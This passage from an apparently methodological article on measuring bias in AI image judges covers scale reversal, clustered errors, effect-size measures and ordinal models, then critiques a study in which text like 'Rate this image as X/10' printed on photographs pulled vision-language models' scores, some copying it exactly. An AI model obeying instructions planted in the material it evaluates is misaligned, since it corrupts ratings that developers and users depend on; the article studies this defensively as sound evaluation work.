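after conversion: 6 − (6 − q + d) = q − d

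average: q

The reversal test does not detect a judge's preference for the middle of the scale. If the judge halves every score's distance from 3, it does so on both the original and reversed scales. The converted scores would then match, with no excess disagreement, even though the ratings are compressed.

The averages agreed slightly better with human ratings than single scores did in 13 of 14 cases. On the benchmarks that involved picking the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. Because averaging any two noisy scores tends to help, Kim and colleagues also compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, for four open-weight judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs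 but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed runs, so most of the gain seems to come from the reversed scale working better there. Averaging both directions makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary choice of scale, but there is little evidence that it removes more error than averaging two runs in the same direction.

### Applying the test to images

The procedure needs no human scores and could be used unchanged with any vision-language model that writes a number on a described scale. For weighted means, which rarely match exactly, average absolute differences would have to replace the agreement rates:

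excess shift = average |run 1 − converted run 2| − average |run 1 − run 3|

The test does not suit reward models that output a number directly, since their prompts contain no scale to reverse.

Kim and colleagues did not test image ratings, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but their results give some reason to expect one. Six of the seven judges had their largest excess disagreement on SummEval for coherence or relevance and their smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the source text. Rating a photograph's beauty is more like rating coherence, because there is nothing to check it against. But the researchers only hypothesize that having a source to check against explains the difference, and this does not fit all their results.

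Reversal might also help to show how a printed number influences a rating. If a model rating on a reversed ten-point scale copies a printed 8, its converted score is 11 − 8 = 3. A logo that makes the picture seem better should raise the converted score whichever way the scale runs. Averaging the scores from the two directions would be a poor remedy for copying, because 8 and 3 average to 5.5 whatever the photograph looks like.

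### Several ratings of one image

Repeated runs produce a lot of data, and it is easy to overstate how much they show. Twenty ratings of one photograph with a logo and twenty without it reveal how the logo affects that photograph, but reveal little about other photographs. Suppose the true shift varies between images with a standard deviation *t*, and single ratings have noise with a standard deviation *s*. With *n* images and *r* ratings of each version, the standard error of the average shift is:

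standard error = √((t² + 2s² ÷ r) ÷ n)

Extra ratings reduce only the part that comes from noise, while extra images reduce both parts. With t = 1 and s = 0.5:

| Images | Ratings of each version | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.173 |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.122 |

Doubling the number of images helps more than rating each one twenty times. Treating the 1,000 differences in the second row as independent would give a standard error of 0.039 instead of 0.143, and a chance result could easily look significant. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where *m* is the number of measurements per image and ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same image. Here ρ is 0.67 and *m* is 20, so the variance is 13.7 times larger and the standard error 3.7 times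 larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that makes a similar adjustment directly from the data.

A simple alternative is to resample by image:

1. Average the repeated ratings of each version and calculate one shift per image.
2. Draw *n* images at random from the *n* in the test, allowing repeats.
3. Average the shifts of the images drawn.
4. Do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

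The library *evalci* (2026) includes a function that resamples whole groups in this way. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates image differences and cue effects together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that gives each group of questions its own baseline. For a cue test with repeated ratings, the mixed model must also let the shift vary between images, or it will understate the uncertainty, as pooling does.

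The right unit for resampling is sometimes larger than an image. The 480 faces in FOCUS came from 48 photographs, so a researcher should resample photographs and keep all ten versions of each together. Kim and colleagues did the same with text, resampling source articles and keeping all the summaries of each together. Shalankin's 700 images came from 14 cities, and a claim about cities in general would require resampling by city. Fourteen cities are too few for standard methods to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5 per cent false alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that standard error ranges can fail in small tests with grouped questions.

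## Stating the size of a shift

A cue test produces two ratings of each image, one with the cue and one without. Many measures can reduce these pairs to a single number, but each loses some information. Six invented images, rated from 1 to 10, are enough to compare the main measures.

| Image | Without the cue | With the cue | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 6 | +1 |
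| D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| F | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.83** | **6.50** | **+0.67** |

### Shifts in points

The mean signed shift, the measure of bias used so far, is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 points. Its uncertainty depends on *s*, the standard deviation of the individual shifts, which is 0.52:

95 per cent confidence interval = mean shift ± t × s ÷ √n

= 0.67 ± 2.57 × 0.52 ÷ √6 = 0.13 to 1.21

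The multiplier *t* is 2.57 for six images and approaches 1.96 as the number of images grows. With so few images and only whole-number shifts, the interval is rough. To compare shifts on scales of different lengths, one can divide each shift by its scale's range. A scale from 1 to 10 has a range of 9 points, so the shift of 0.67 points is 7.4 per cent of the range. This percentage can make a shift look small if a model uses only part of the scale. The original scores here run from 4 to 8, and 0.67 points is a sixth of that range.

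The mean signed shift hides movements in opposite directions. Suppose another cue pulled the six scores towards the middle and turned them into 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6. The shifts would be +2, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −2, which average zero although every score moved. The mean absolute shift ignores the signs:

mean absolute shift = sum of |shift| ÷ n = 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33

This measure hides the direction, and noise alone keeps it above zero. Suppose a model writes 6 or 7 for a photograph with equal probability, whatever the cue. Two ratings will differ by a point half the time, so the mean absolute shift will be about 0.5 while the signed shift averages zero. If the noise in each rating is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ, the expected value is:

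expected absolute shift from noise alone = 2σ ÷ √π ≈ 1.13σ

As more images are added, the mean absolute shift settles at 1.13σ instead of zero, so it means little unless the noise floor is given too.

### Percentages

Percentage change divides the shift by the average score without the cue:

percentage change = 0.67 ÷ 5.83 = 11.4 per cent

The percentage change depends on where the scale starts. If a researcher relabels the same ten levels 0 to 9, every score falls by one point, the shift stays at 0.67 and the average without the cue becomes 4.83. The percentage change becomes 13.8 per cent, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Percentages make sense for weights and prices because zero means none of the quantity, but a rating of 1 for "bad" does not mean one unit of quality.

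Percentages also exaggerate shifts in low scores. In Hwang and colleagues' test of plain borders, for instance, a rise from 1.38 to 1.61 is almost 17 per cent but only 0.23 points. The percentage also depends on the method of averaging. Calculating a percentage for each of the six images and then averaging them gives 13.2 per cent instead of 11.4, because image A's single point counts as 25 per cent and image E's as only 14. A reader can convert a percentage back into points only if the paper gives the original average and the method.

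### Cohen's d and its denominators

Cohen's d divides the mean shift by a standard deviation. Researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales, but with matched pairs they have to choose which standard deviation to use:

| Denominator | Value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the shifts | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| Standard deviation of the original scores | 1.47 | 0.45 |

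By common benchmarks, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the effect in the same six pairs is either large or just short of medium. Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that these benchmarks are arbitrary.

The two versions differ because ratings of the same image tend to be similar. With SD₁ and SD₂ for the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and *r* for the correlation between them:

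standard deviation of the shifts = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

= √(1.47² + 1.22² − 2 × 0.94 × 1.47 × 1.22) = 0.52

A higher correlation makes this denominator smaller and d larger, so dividing by it measures how consistent the shift is. A model that added exactly 0.01 points to every image's rating would have an infinite d.

Lakens describes a disagreement among statisticians about the paired version of Cohen's d. Some call it an overestimate, since pairing makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger. Others reply that differences between the people or items tested are irrelevant to the question and should not reduce the effect size. In his invented example, two films receive ten ratings each, and their average ratings differ by one point. Cohen's d is 1.13 if different people rated the two films and 1.50 if the same people rated both. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting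 the difference again, a researcher would need 44 people if each film had different raters and 8 if the same people rated both.

The spread of the shifts is thus the right denominator for planning how many images to test. For reporting the size of a shift, Lakens generally prefers a denominator based on the spread of the scores, such as the average of the two standard deviations, which gives 0.49 for the six images. When the treatment may have changed the spread, he recommends using only the standard deviation of the original scores (Glass's delta). A cue can easily change the spread, for example by pushing high scores against the top of the scale.

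Even this version depends on the collection of images. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.47, a shift of 0.67 points would give a d of 1.33. A researcher who tests a cue on photographs of similar quality will therefore report a larger d than one who uses photographs of mixed quality, even if the cue adds the same number of points in both tests.

### Cliff's delta and eta squared

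Cliff's delta uses only the order of the scores. A researcher compares every score with the cue to every score without it:

Cliff's delta = (pairs in which the score with the cue is higher − pairs in which it is lower) ÷ all pairs

With six scores in each condition, there are 36 pairs to compare. The score with the cue is higher in 20, lower in 9 and equal in 7, so delta is (20 − 9) ÷ 36 = 0.31. Delta can range from −1 to 1. *Effects of the Synbiotic Formulation EDC-HHA01 on Glucose Regulation in Adults*, a clinical trial that uses the measure, counts anything from 0.147 to 0.33 as small.

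Delta hides distance. If every score with the cue is higher than every score without it, delta is 1 whether the gap is one point or five. It also ignores the matching, since most of the 36 comparisons are between different images. Comparing each image only with itself gives four rises, no falls and two ties, or (4 − 0) ÷ 6 = 0.67. (This happens to equal the mean shift only because every image that moved did so by one point.)

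Eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that goes with the cue. Variation here means a sum of squares, which adds up the squared distances from an average. Software often reports partial eta squared instead, which leaves differences between the images out of the denominator:

eta squared = cue variation ÷ total variation = 1.33 ÷ 19.67 = 0.07

partial eta squared = cue variation ÷ (cue variation + error variation) = 1.33 ÷ (1.33 + 0.67) = 0.67

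A reader could learn that the cue explains 7 per cent of the variation or 67 per cent, depending on which version of eta squared is reported. In Lakens's film example, partial eta squared is 0.26 when different people rate each film and 0.71 when the same people rate every film. Neither version shows whether scores went up or down, and ordinary eta squared shrinks when a researcher adds more varied images.

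### The slope of score on cue

Some cues have a strength, such as a number printed on the photograph. A straight line fitted to the scores then gives the change in rating for each unit of the cue. With *c* for the cue's strength, *y* for the score and a bar for an average:

slope = Σ(c − c̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(c − c̄)²

In the earlier invented experiment with boxes, the average ratings were 4.9, 5.5 and 6.2 when the printed number was 2, 5 and 8, respectively. The slope is 3.9 ÷ 18 = 0.22, so each extra point in the printed number adds about a fifth of a point to the rating. A slope of 0 would mean the number's size made no difference, and a model that copied the number would have a slope of 1. For a cue that is only present or absent, coded as 1 or 0, the slope is the mean shift.

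A slope leaves out any effect that is the same at every strength of the cue, such as the 0.4 points by which the empty box lowered every rating. It also assumes that ratings change linearly with the cue's strength. If a model's ratings move toward moderate numbers but not extreme ones, they will rise and then fall back as the number increases, and the slope may be close to zero.

### Measures of agreement

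The mean absolute error compares ratings with reference scores instead of with each other:

mean absolute error = sum of |model's score − reference score| ÷ n

Like accuracy, mean absolute error can improve when a cue biases the ratings. If people had given the six images 5, 6, 5, 6, 8 and 8, the model's error would be 0.50 without the cue and 0.17 with it, because the cue happens to offset the model's tendency to rate lower than people do. Researchers should therefore treat the change in error and the shift as separate results.

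Medical researchers often need to know whether one instrument can replace another, which is close to asking whether ratings with a cue can stand in for ratings without it. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed reporting a range that should contain about 95 per cent of the individual differences:

limits of agreement = mean shift ± 1.96 × s

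= 0.67 ± 1.96 × 0.52 = −0.35 to 1.68

The confidence interval from 0.13 to 1.21 is for the average shift and narrows as images are added, whereas the limits of agreement describe shifts on single images and do not narrow in this way. The limits are more informative for a photographer whose one picture carries a logo. They are also estimates, with a standard error of about √(3s² ÷ n), or 0.37 here. They rely on the shifts being equally large across the scale and roughly normal, but these six shifts are not normal because they are all 0 or 1.

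Bland and Altman tested two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. In 17 people, the first readings from the two meters had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by only 2.1 litres per minute on average. But the limits of agreement were −79.7 and 75.5 litres per minute, which the researchers considered unacceptable for clinical use. The correlation was high partly because the readings covered a wide range. It was 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above.

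They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings. A cue that raises the scores of bad images and lowers those of good ones appears there as a downward slope. Plotting against the original score alone can create a slope from noise, because the highest scores are partly due to luck. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85 per cent of agreement studies in medicine used the limits of agreement.

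The concordance coefficient, introduced by Lin in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), condenses agreement into one number. It equals 1 only if every pair of scores is identical:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance without the cue + variance with it + (difference between averages)²)

= 2 × 1.42 ÷ (1.81 + 1.25 + 0.44) = 0.81

These variances and the covariance divide by the number of images, as Lin suggested. Dividing by one less, as for the standard deviations above, would give 0.83. The correlation is 0.94 with either method. VSNi, a company that makes statistical software, explains the gap by splitting the coefficient into two factors:

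concordance = correlation × 2 ÷ (v + 1/v + u²)

Here *v* is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and *u* is the difference between the averages divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. For the six images, *v* is 1.20 and *u* is 0.54, so the second factor is 0.86. It would be 0.98 if the averages were equal, so the shift in the average causes most of the drop below 1.

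*Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT* compares two programs for analysing heart scans and calls concordance the most appropriate test of whether two methods are equivalent. Concordance is less useful for describing a bias. Its formula squares the difference between the averages, so a rise and a fall of the same size affect it equally, and a low value may come from noise, a shift or a change in spread. It also depends on how varied the images are. If both sets of scores were twice as spread out, with the same shift and correlation, concordance would be 0.89 instead of 0.81.

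### The share of decisions changed

When a rating leads to a decision, one can count the images whose result changes:

share of decisions changed = images that pass in one condition and fail in the other ÷ all images

If images pass at 6 or higher, the cue turns images B and C from fails into passes, which is 33 per cent of the six images. As in the earlier logo example, the result depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 or 8, one image changes (17 per cent), and with a cut-off of 7 none does, although four of the six scores rose.

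A small average error does not guarantee a small error in decisions. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of text judges with workers who rated AI-written work from their own occupations. On a nine-point scale, 7 meant acceptable without edits. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average error, 0.12 points too high, but it accepted 78.4 per cent of the responses, while the workers accepted 61.1 per cent. Its scores had 0.83 times the spread of the workers' scores, and many lay close to the cut-off. Across all configurations, the acceptance rate ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent.

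The researchers then simulated choosing a judge on half of the tasks and using it on the other half. Choosing the judge that best ordered pairs of responses gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Choosing the one with the most accurate acceptance rate reduced this to 5.8 points. The judge with the smallest average error was always GPT-OSS-120B, and choosing it gave an error of 17.3 points.

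Lyu and Thompson recalibrated the judges to predict the workers' mean ratings, which almost eliminated the average error, but applying the cut-off to the corrected scores still left a typical error of 10.7 points in the acceptance rate. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points. Predicting the same probability for every response worked about as well, so a correct acceptance rate does not show that a judge can tell which responses are acceptable. Comparing only the two pass rates in matched pairs has the same weakness, because passes that become fails can cancel out fails that become passes.

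### Why a p-value is not a size

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cue had no effect. For matched pairs, it comes from a statistic that combines consistency with the number of images:

t = mean shift ÷ (s ÷ √n) = Cohen's d using the spread of the shifts × √n

For the six images, t is 1.29 × √6 = 3.16, which gives p = 0.025. If another cue adds only 0.05 points on average, with the same spread of shifts, testing it on 600 images gives t = 2.37 and p = 0.018. The second cue has the smaller p-value, although its effect is thirteen times weaker.

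In one of Bland and Altman's examples, two devices for measuring oxygen in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.70. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. But the limits of agreement, −2.0 and 2.8, were narrow enough for the researchers to conclude that one device could replace the other. Conversely, a large shift measured on only a few images may not be statistically significant.

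Psychologists have largely accepted this argument. According to *Generalized Cohen's d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings*, the share of articles in prominent American Psychological Association journals that reported effect sizes alongside significance tests rose from 48 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in 20 years.

### Whether ratings can be averaged

Most of these measures treat ratings as an interval scale, with steps of equal size. The exceptions are Cliff's delta and the share of decisions changed, which need only the order of the levels. *A method for ordinal outcomes* illustrates unequal steps with injury severity ratings, where the step from 1 to 2 might be much larger than from 9 to 10.

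Unequal steps between ratings can reverse a result. Suppose a model rates two photographs both 5 without a logo, and 3 and 8 with it. The average rises from 5 to 5.5. But if the difference in quality between a 5 and an 8 is worth only one point, the 8 should count as a 6, and the average with the logo is 4.5, lower than the 5 without it.

Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that such errors are a serious problem. They show that averaging ratings can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversed differences, and that averaging over several rating questions does not fix this. In the psychology journals they surveyed, every article that mentioned the agree-disagree format and analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. Katoch and colleagues make the same criticism of model leaderboards.

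The usual alternative is an ordered probit model. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden impression that can take any value, and that thresholds divide the range of impressions into rating levels. The steps between thresholds need not be equal. If τₖ is the threshold above level *k*, and η is the average impression, then:

probability of rating k = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

The random part of the impression has a standard deviation of 1, and Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given point. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), the average impression is 0 and the thresholds are −1 and 1, so the level between them has a probability of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. The table uses these thresholds for an invented three-level scale and adds a cue that raises the impression by 0.5.

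| Image | Cue | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (η = 0) | No | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Medium | Yes | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.24 |
| Good (η = 1.5) | No | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 2.69 |
| Good | Yes | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 2.84 |

The average rating rises by 0.24 for the medium image and by 0.15 for the good one, although the cue raises both impressions by 0.5. The good image's rating rises less because it is already closer to the top of the scale. Comparing the averages would therefore wrongly suggest that the cue has less influence on good images. An ordered probit model fitted to enough ratings would recover the 0.5 shift in both cases, provided its assumptions held.

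Such models may also detect small effects better. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated experiments in which people rated computer-generated text. An ordered probit model with 50 texts detected differences about as often as a standard linear model with 100. The comparison favours the ordinal model, however, because they generated the simulated ratings from an ordered probit model. They object that an earlier study favoured the linear model by simulating its ratings as equally spaced numbers.

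Defenders of averaging cite studies going back to the 1930s in which standard tests gave reliable results with skewed data and uneven scales. This is a fair answer to the worry about false alarms, but a test can have the right false alarm rate even when the size it gives in points has no fixed meaning.

A better defence of the mean shift applies when someone uses the ratings as numbers. If a developer trains an image generator on a judge's scores, an extra half point changes the training whether or not it corresponds to a fixed amount of quality, so the mean shift in points measures what matters. The ordered probit estimate is less useful here because its unit is the standard deviation of an unobservable impression. *A Brief Introduction on Latent Variable Based Ordinal Regression Models* concludes that there is no broad consensus on how to analyse ordinal responses, partly because the right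 method depends on the question.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, think both sides overlook the more basic question of whether any single summary fits the data. In one of their invented examples, 100 marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The students are sadder on average, but more marines than students answer "always" (30 versus 20) and more also answer "never" (40 versus 5). Neither an average nor a rank-based test describes this pattern well. A logo that made a model give more 1s and more 10s would cause the same problem.

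Their remedy is to check first whether one group has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every cut-off as the other. If it does, the direction of the difference does not depend on the spacing of the levels. The scores for the six images pass this check, because none fell. Unequal steps could still change the size of the shift. If the step from 5 to 6 were twice as large as the others, the mean shift would be 1.00 instead of 0.67.

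The mean shift in points is a sound description of how a cue changes the ratings of the images in a test. A claim about how much the cue improves the judge's impression of those images needs an ordinal model, or at least a check that the shift keeps its direction when the points on the scale are spaced differently. Even an ordinal model cannot show why the ratings changed. Howcroft and Rieser point out that raising the hidden impression is mathematically the same as lowering all the thresholds, so such a model cannot distinguish a logo that makes a picture seem better from one that makes the judge more lenient.

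Researchers have started to use these methods with language models. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) fits an ordered probit model to ratings of how a model behaves. Neighbouring levels share information, so observing a 5 also raises the estimated probability of a 4, which helps when there are few ratings. *AGORA* (2026) combines several judges and gives each its own thresholds, so a 7 from a lenient judge can indicate lower quality than a 7 from a strict one. It also estimates how sharply each judge's ratings respond to quality. A one-point shift may likewise mean more from one judge than from another, which makes shifts hard to compare between judges.

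### What to report

A useful report of a shift contains:

1. The model version, the prompt, the range of the scale and the method for obtaining each score. Liu and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether they calculated averages from token probabilities or from written answers.
2. The number of images, the number of ratings of each version, and any grouping of the images, such as several versions of one photograph.
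3. The average score in each condition and the mean signed shift in points, with a confidence interval.
4. The mean absolute shift, next to the same figure for repeated ratings of unchanged images.
5. The distribution of the individual shifts or the limits of agreement, and the standard deviation of the scores in each condition.
6. The denominator, if the report gives Cohen's d, and the baseline, if it gives a percentage.
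7. The share of decisions changed at the cut-off in use and at several others. Lyu and Thompson's reporting standard asks for a similar range of cut-offs.
8. The smallest shift that would matter in practice, which Bland and Altman advise defining in advance.
9. The paired scores themselves, so that readers can calculate any other measure.

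## Numbers written on the image

A printed number is a convenient cue for a test because researchers can raise it in equal steps and compare it directly with the rating. Psychologists use the term anchoring when a person's estimate moves towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who had first seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than people who had first seen 10. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the experiment with language models and told them that a roulette wheel had landed on the number, so it was clearly irrelevant to the answer.

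*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) uses "anchored" more loosely, to describe models that keep returning to the same few values when they estimate the slant of a surface, even though nobody has shown them a number. A test with printed numbers does not measure this tendency in how models use a scale.

### Seven hundred street photographs

Shalankin ran the main experiment on printed numbers and image ratings, using 700 photographs from Google Street View, 50 from each of 14 cities. Shalankin printed "Rate this image as X/10" at a random position on each photograph, in black letters on a white background. There was one version for each X of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which made 4,200 numbered images in addition to the clean originals. The letters were 100 pixels high on images 2,048 pixels wide, so the sentence probably took up about half the width.

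Six open models rated the images: Qwen3-VL-8B and five models of about four billion parameters. The simple prompt asked for a record with a field called "score", from 0 to 10, "rating the visual appeal of this image". A second prompt told the model to analyse the image step by step first. Qwen3.5-4B ran at temperature 0.7 and the others at zero.

All six models probably rated the clean photographs, although the paper mentions clean baselines for only three. Its significance tests compare 189 pairs of conditions. The six numbers and the clean version make seven conditions, or 21 pairs, for each combination of model and prompt, so 189 pairs would cover nine combinations. This fits three models tested with both prompts and three with one.

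| Model | Eta squared | Mean absolute shift | Correlation between printed number and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.77 | 2.42 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.55 | 2.24 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.44 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| E | 0.37 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The letters stand for Qwen3-VL-4B, MiniCPM-V-4, Gemma-3-4b and Qwen3.5-4B, but their full order is unknown because Shalankin identifies only the models in the first and last rows in the discussion.

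A model that simply copied the number written on the image would move its score by an average of 3.0 points for any photograph with a clean score between 4 and 6. If the clean score is 5, for example, the six numbers are 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5 points away from it. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores moved about four fifths as far as copying would have moved them, and Gemma-4-E4B's about a fifth. Some of Gemma-4-E4B's shift may be noise, because Shalankin reports no repeated ratings of the same image.

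### Why the two measures disagree

Model D has a higher eta squared than model C (0.63 against 0.44) but a smaller mean absolute shift (1.36 against 1.60). This is probably because eta squared is a share of the total variation, so it shrinks when a model's scores vary more from one photograph to another.

Suppose each extra point in the printed number adds 0.3 points to a model's rating. The numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a variance of 11.67, so the variance between the averages is:

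0.3² × 11.67 = 1.05

If scores with the same printed number have a standard deviation of 0.8, eta squared is 1.05 ÷ (1.05 + 0.64) = 0.62. If they have a standard deviation of 1.2, it is 1.05 ÷ (1.05 + 1.44) = 0.42. The printed number shifts scores by the same amount in both cases, but eta squared makes a model look much more susceptible if it gives most photographs nearly the same score. Shalankin writes that susceptibility varies by a factor of 4.3 across the six models, which is the ratio of the largest eta squared to the smallest. The corresponding ratio for mean absolute shifts is 3.8.

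Model B's figures suggest that its scores did not rise steadily with the number. A squared correlation gives the share of variance that a straight line explains, which for model B is 0.53² = 0.28, only about half of its eta squared. Its scores may have followed moderate numbers and resisted extreme ones. (The clean photographs may also count as a seventh group in eta squared, which would account for part of the gap.)

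### Copying and partial movement

With the simple prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B gave all 700 photographs a score equal to the printed number when that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. A printed 8 raised its average score by 3.37 points, which implies an average of 4.63 without a printed number. A printed 0 lowered the average by 3.99 points, to 0.64.

Psychologists often express the pull of an anchor as an index:

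anchoring index = (average with the high number − average with the low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

The index is the change in a model's average score divided by the change in the printed number, so a model that always copies the number has an index of 1. When the printed number went from 0 to 8, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose by 7.36 points, an index of 0.92, and MiniCPM-V-4's rose by 2.97 points, an index of 0.37.

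An index between 0 and 1 can describe two different behaviours. Suppose a model rates every photograph in a set 5 without a number, and its ratings average 6 when an 8 is printed on each photograph. The model may have raised every rating by one point, or it may have copied the 8 on a third of the photographs and left the other ratings unchanged. The mean shift and the mean absolute shift are 1.0 in both cases, so the two behaviours can be distinguished only by looking at the individual shifts. The distinction matters in practice because two thirds of the ratings are still sound in the second case.

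### An instruction, a label or an anchor

The text "Rate this image as 8/10" gives an instruction as well as a number, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw the number 65 but were not told to answer with it. A model that answers 8 may therefore be following the instruction, and Qwen3-VL-8B's perfect copying looks more like that than like a judgement shifted by the number.

Shalankin tested four wordings on Qwen3-VL-4B, MiniCPM-V-4 and Gemma-4-E4B. "Score: X/10" generally had the strongest effect even though it contains no instruction, so a model does not need to be told to follow the number. With "Score: 8/10" on the image, Qwen3-VL-4B copied the 8 every time, which raised its average by 1.76 points.

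But with that wording, the prompt asked for a field called "score" and the image contained a line that began with "Score", so a model might have copied the value from the image, as it would the total on a photographed receipt. This would be a serious fault in a judge, but a model could misunderstand the task in this way without any change in how appealing it judges the photograph to be.

"Another person rated this X/10" usually had the weakest effect of the four wordings. With a printed 2, it lowered Gemma-4-E4B's average rating by 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 for "Score: 2/10", though an 8 had a moderate effect on the same model (Cohen's d of 0.47). It is the only wording that offers real evidence, since another person's opinion is some indication of how appealing a photograph is. A rater that weighed the numbers as evidence should have changed its ratings most for this wording, so the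 models were probably using the numbers in a cruder way.

Shalankin's conclusion that models are susceptible to all four wordings is too broad, because a bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. All four wordings also look like ratings out of ten, so none is as clearly irrelevant as a number from a roulette wheel. The experiment shows that a rating printed on a picture can override a model's own, but it does not distinguish anchoring, in the psychologists' sense, from obedience or transcription. If the question is limited to what the photograph shows, all three are magnitude biases, but they need different remedies. Training a model to disregard commands inside images would help against obedience and might do nothing about anchoring.

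### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking for step-by-step analysis made the ratings of clean photographs more stable. The two configurations that had differed by 0.70 points on average with direct answers differed by only 0.03 points with reasoning (4.90 and 4.93). The printed number still influenced the ratings, however, and Shalankin found a substantial correlation between number and score with both prompts.

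The two prompts also differ in more than the request to reason. The published step-by-step prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 but leaves out the words about visual appeal. A model that isn't told what to rate may be more likely to use a rating written on the image. A fair test would keep the question the same and add only the request for analysis.

Results for text models conflict too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews two studies, one with a panel of 11 models and one on price negotiations, in which reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors. In a third study, stronger GPT models kept following anchors despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the number.

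### The comparison with blur

Shalankin's abstract claims that the effects of printed numbers are 2.5 times larger than "severe image quality degradation". The figure comes from Qwen3-VL-4B, which also rated the 700 photographs with three levels of blur and three levels of JPEG compression. Its mean absolute shift was 0.85 points for the damaged images and 2.09 for the numbered ones:

2.09 ÷ 0.85 = 2.46

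But the average of 0.85 includes mild damage, so comparing against it exaggerates the effect of a printed number. For this model, a printed number had about the same average effect as the strongest blur, which lowered scores by 2.15 points.

The ratio also depends on which numbers and which kinds of damage a researcher picks. A model that always copied the written number and rated clean photographs 5 would have a mean absolute shift of 3.0 across all six numbers, but 1.0 if the researcher had tested just 4 and 6.

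Shalankin uses the same comparison to argue that the effect can't come from the way the text changes the picture. Blur is the wrong control for this because it damages the whole image without covering any of it. The study needed an empty white box as a control, although a box could hardly explain why Qwen3-VL-8B's average ratings for a printed 0 and a printed 8 differ by more than seven points.

No person rated the photographs, so it is unclear what the clean scores represent. The scores correlated only weakly (absolute correlation below 0.3) with two standard automatic measures of image quality. Human ratings would clarify what the scores represent and show how much the written numbers worsened them.

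The experiment is also less novel than Shalankin suggests in writing that no earlier work had examined how printed text affects continuous ratings. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues had already measured how words printed on generated images changed the scores of eight judges, though they did not print numbers.

### Reading the number from inside the model

Shalankin also looked for the printed number inside the five models that ran on local computers. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. These models had between 33 and 43 layers, each of which produced a list of 2,560 numbers. A probe is a simple statistical model used to predict something from such a list. Shalankin used one set of probes to predict which of the six numbers was on the image, where guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, and another set to predict the score that the model would give to a clean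 photograph.

| Model | Layers | Layer where accuracy on the printed number levels off | Best layer for predicting the score | Variance in scores explained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 33 | 12 | 16 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37 | 14 | 21 | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33 | 12 | 20 | 69% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 43 | 12 | 29 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 36 | 34 | 34 | 85% |

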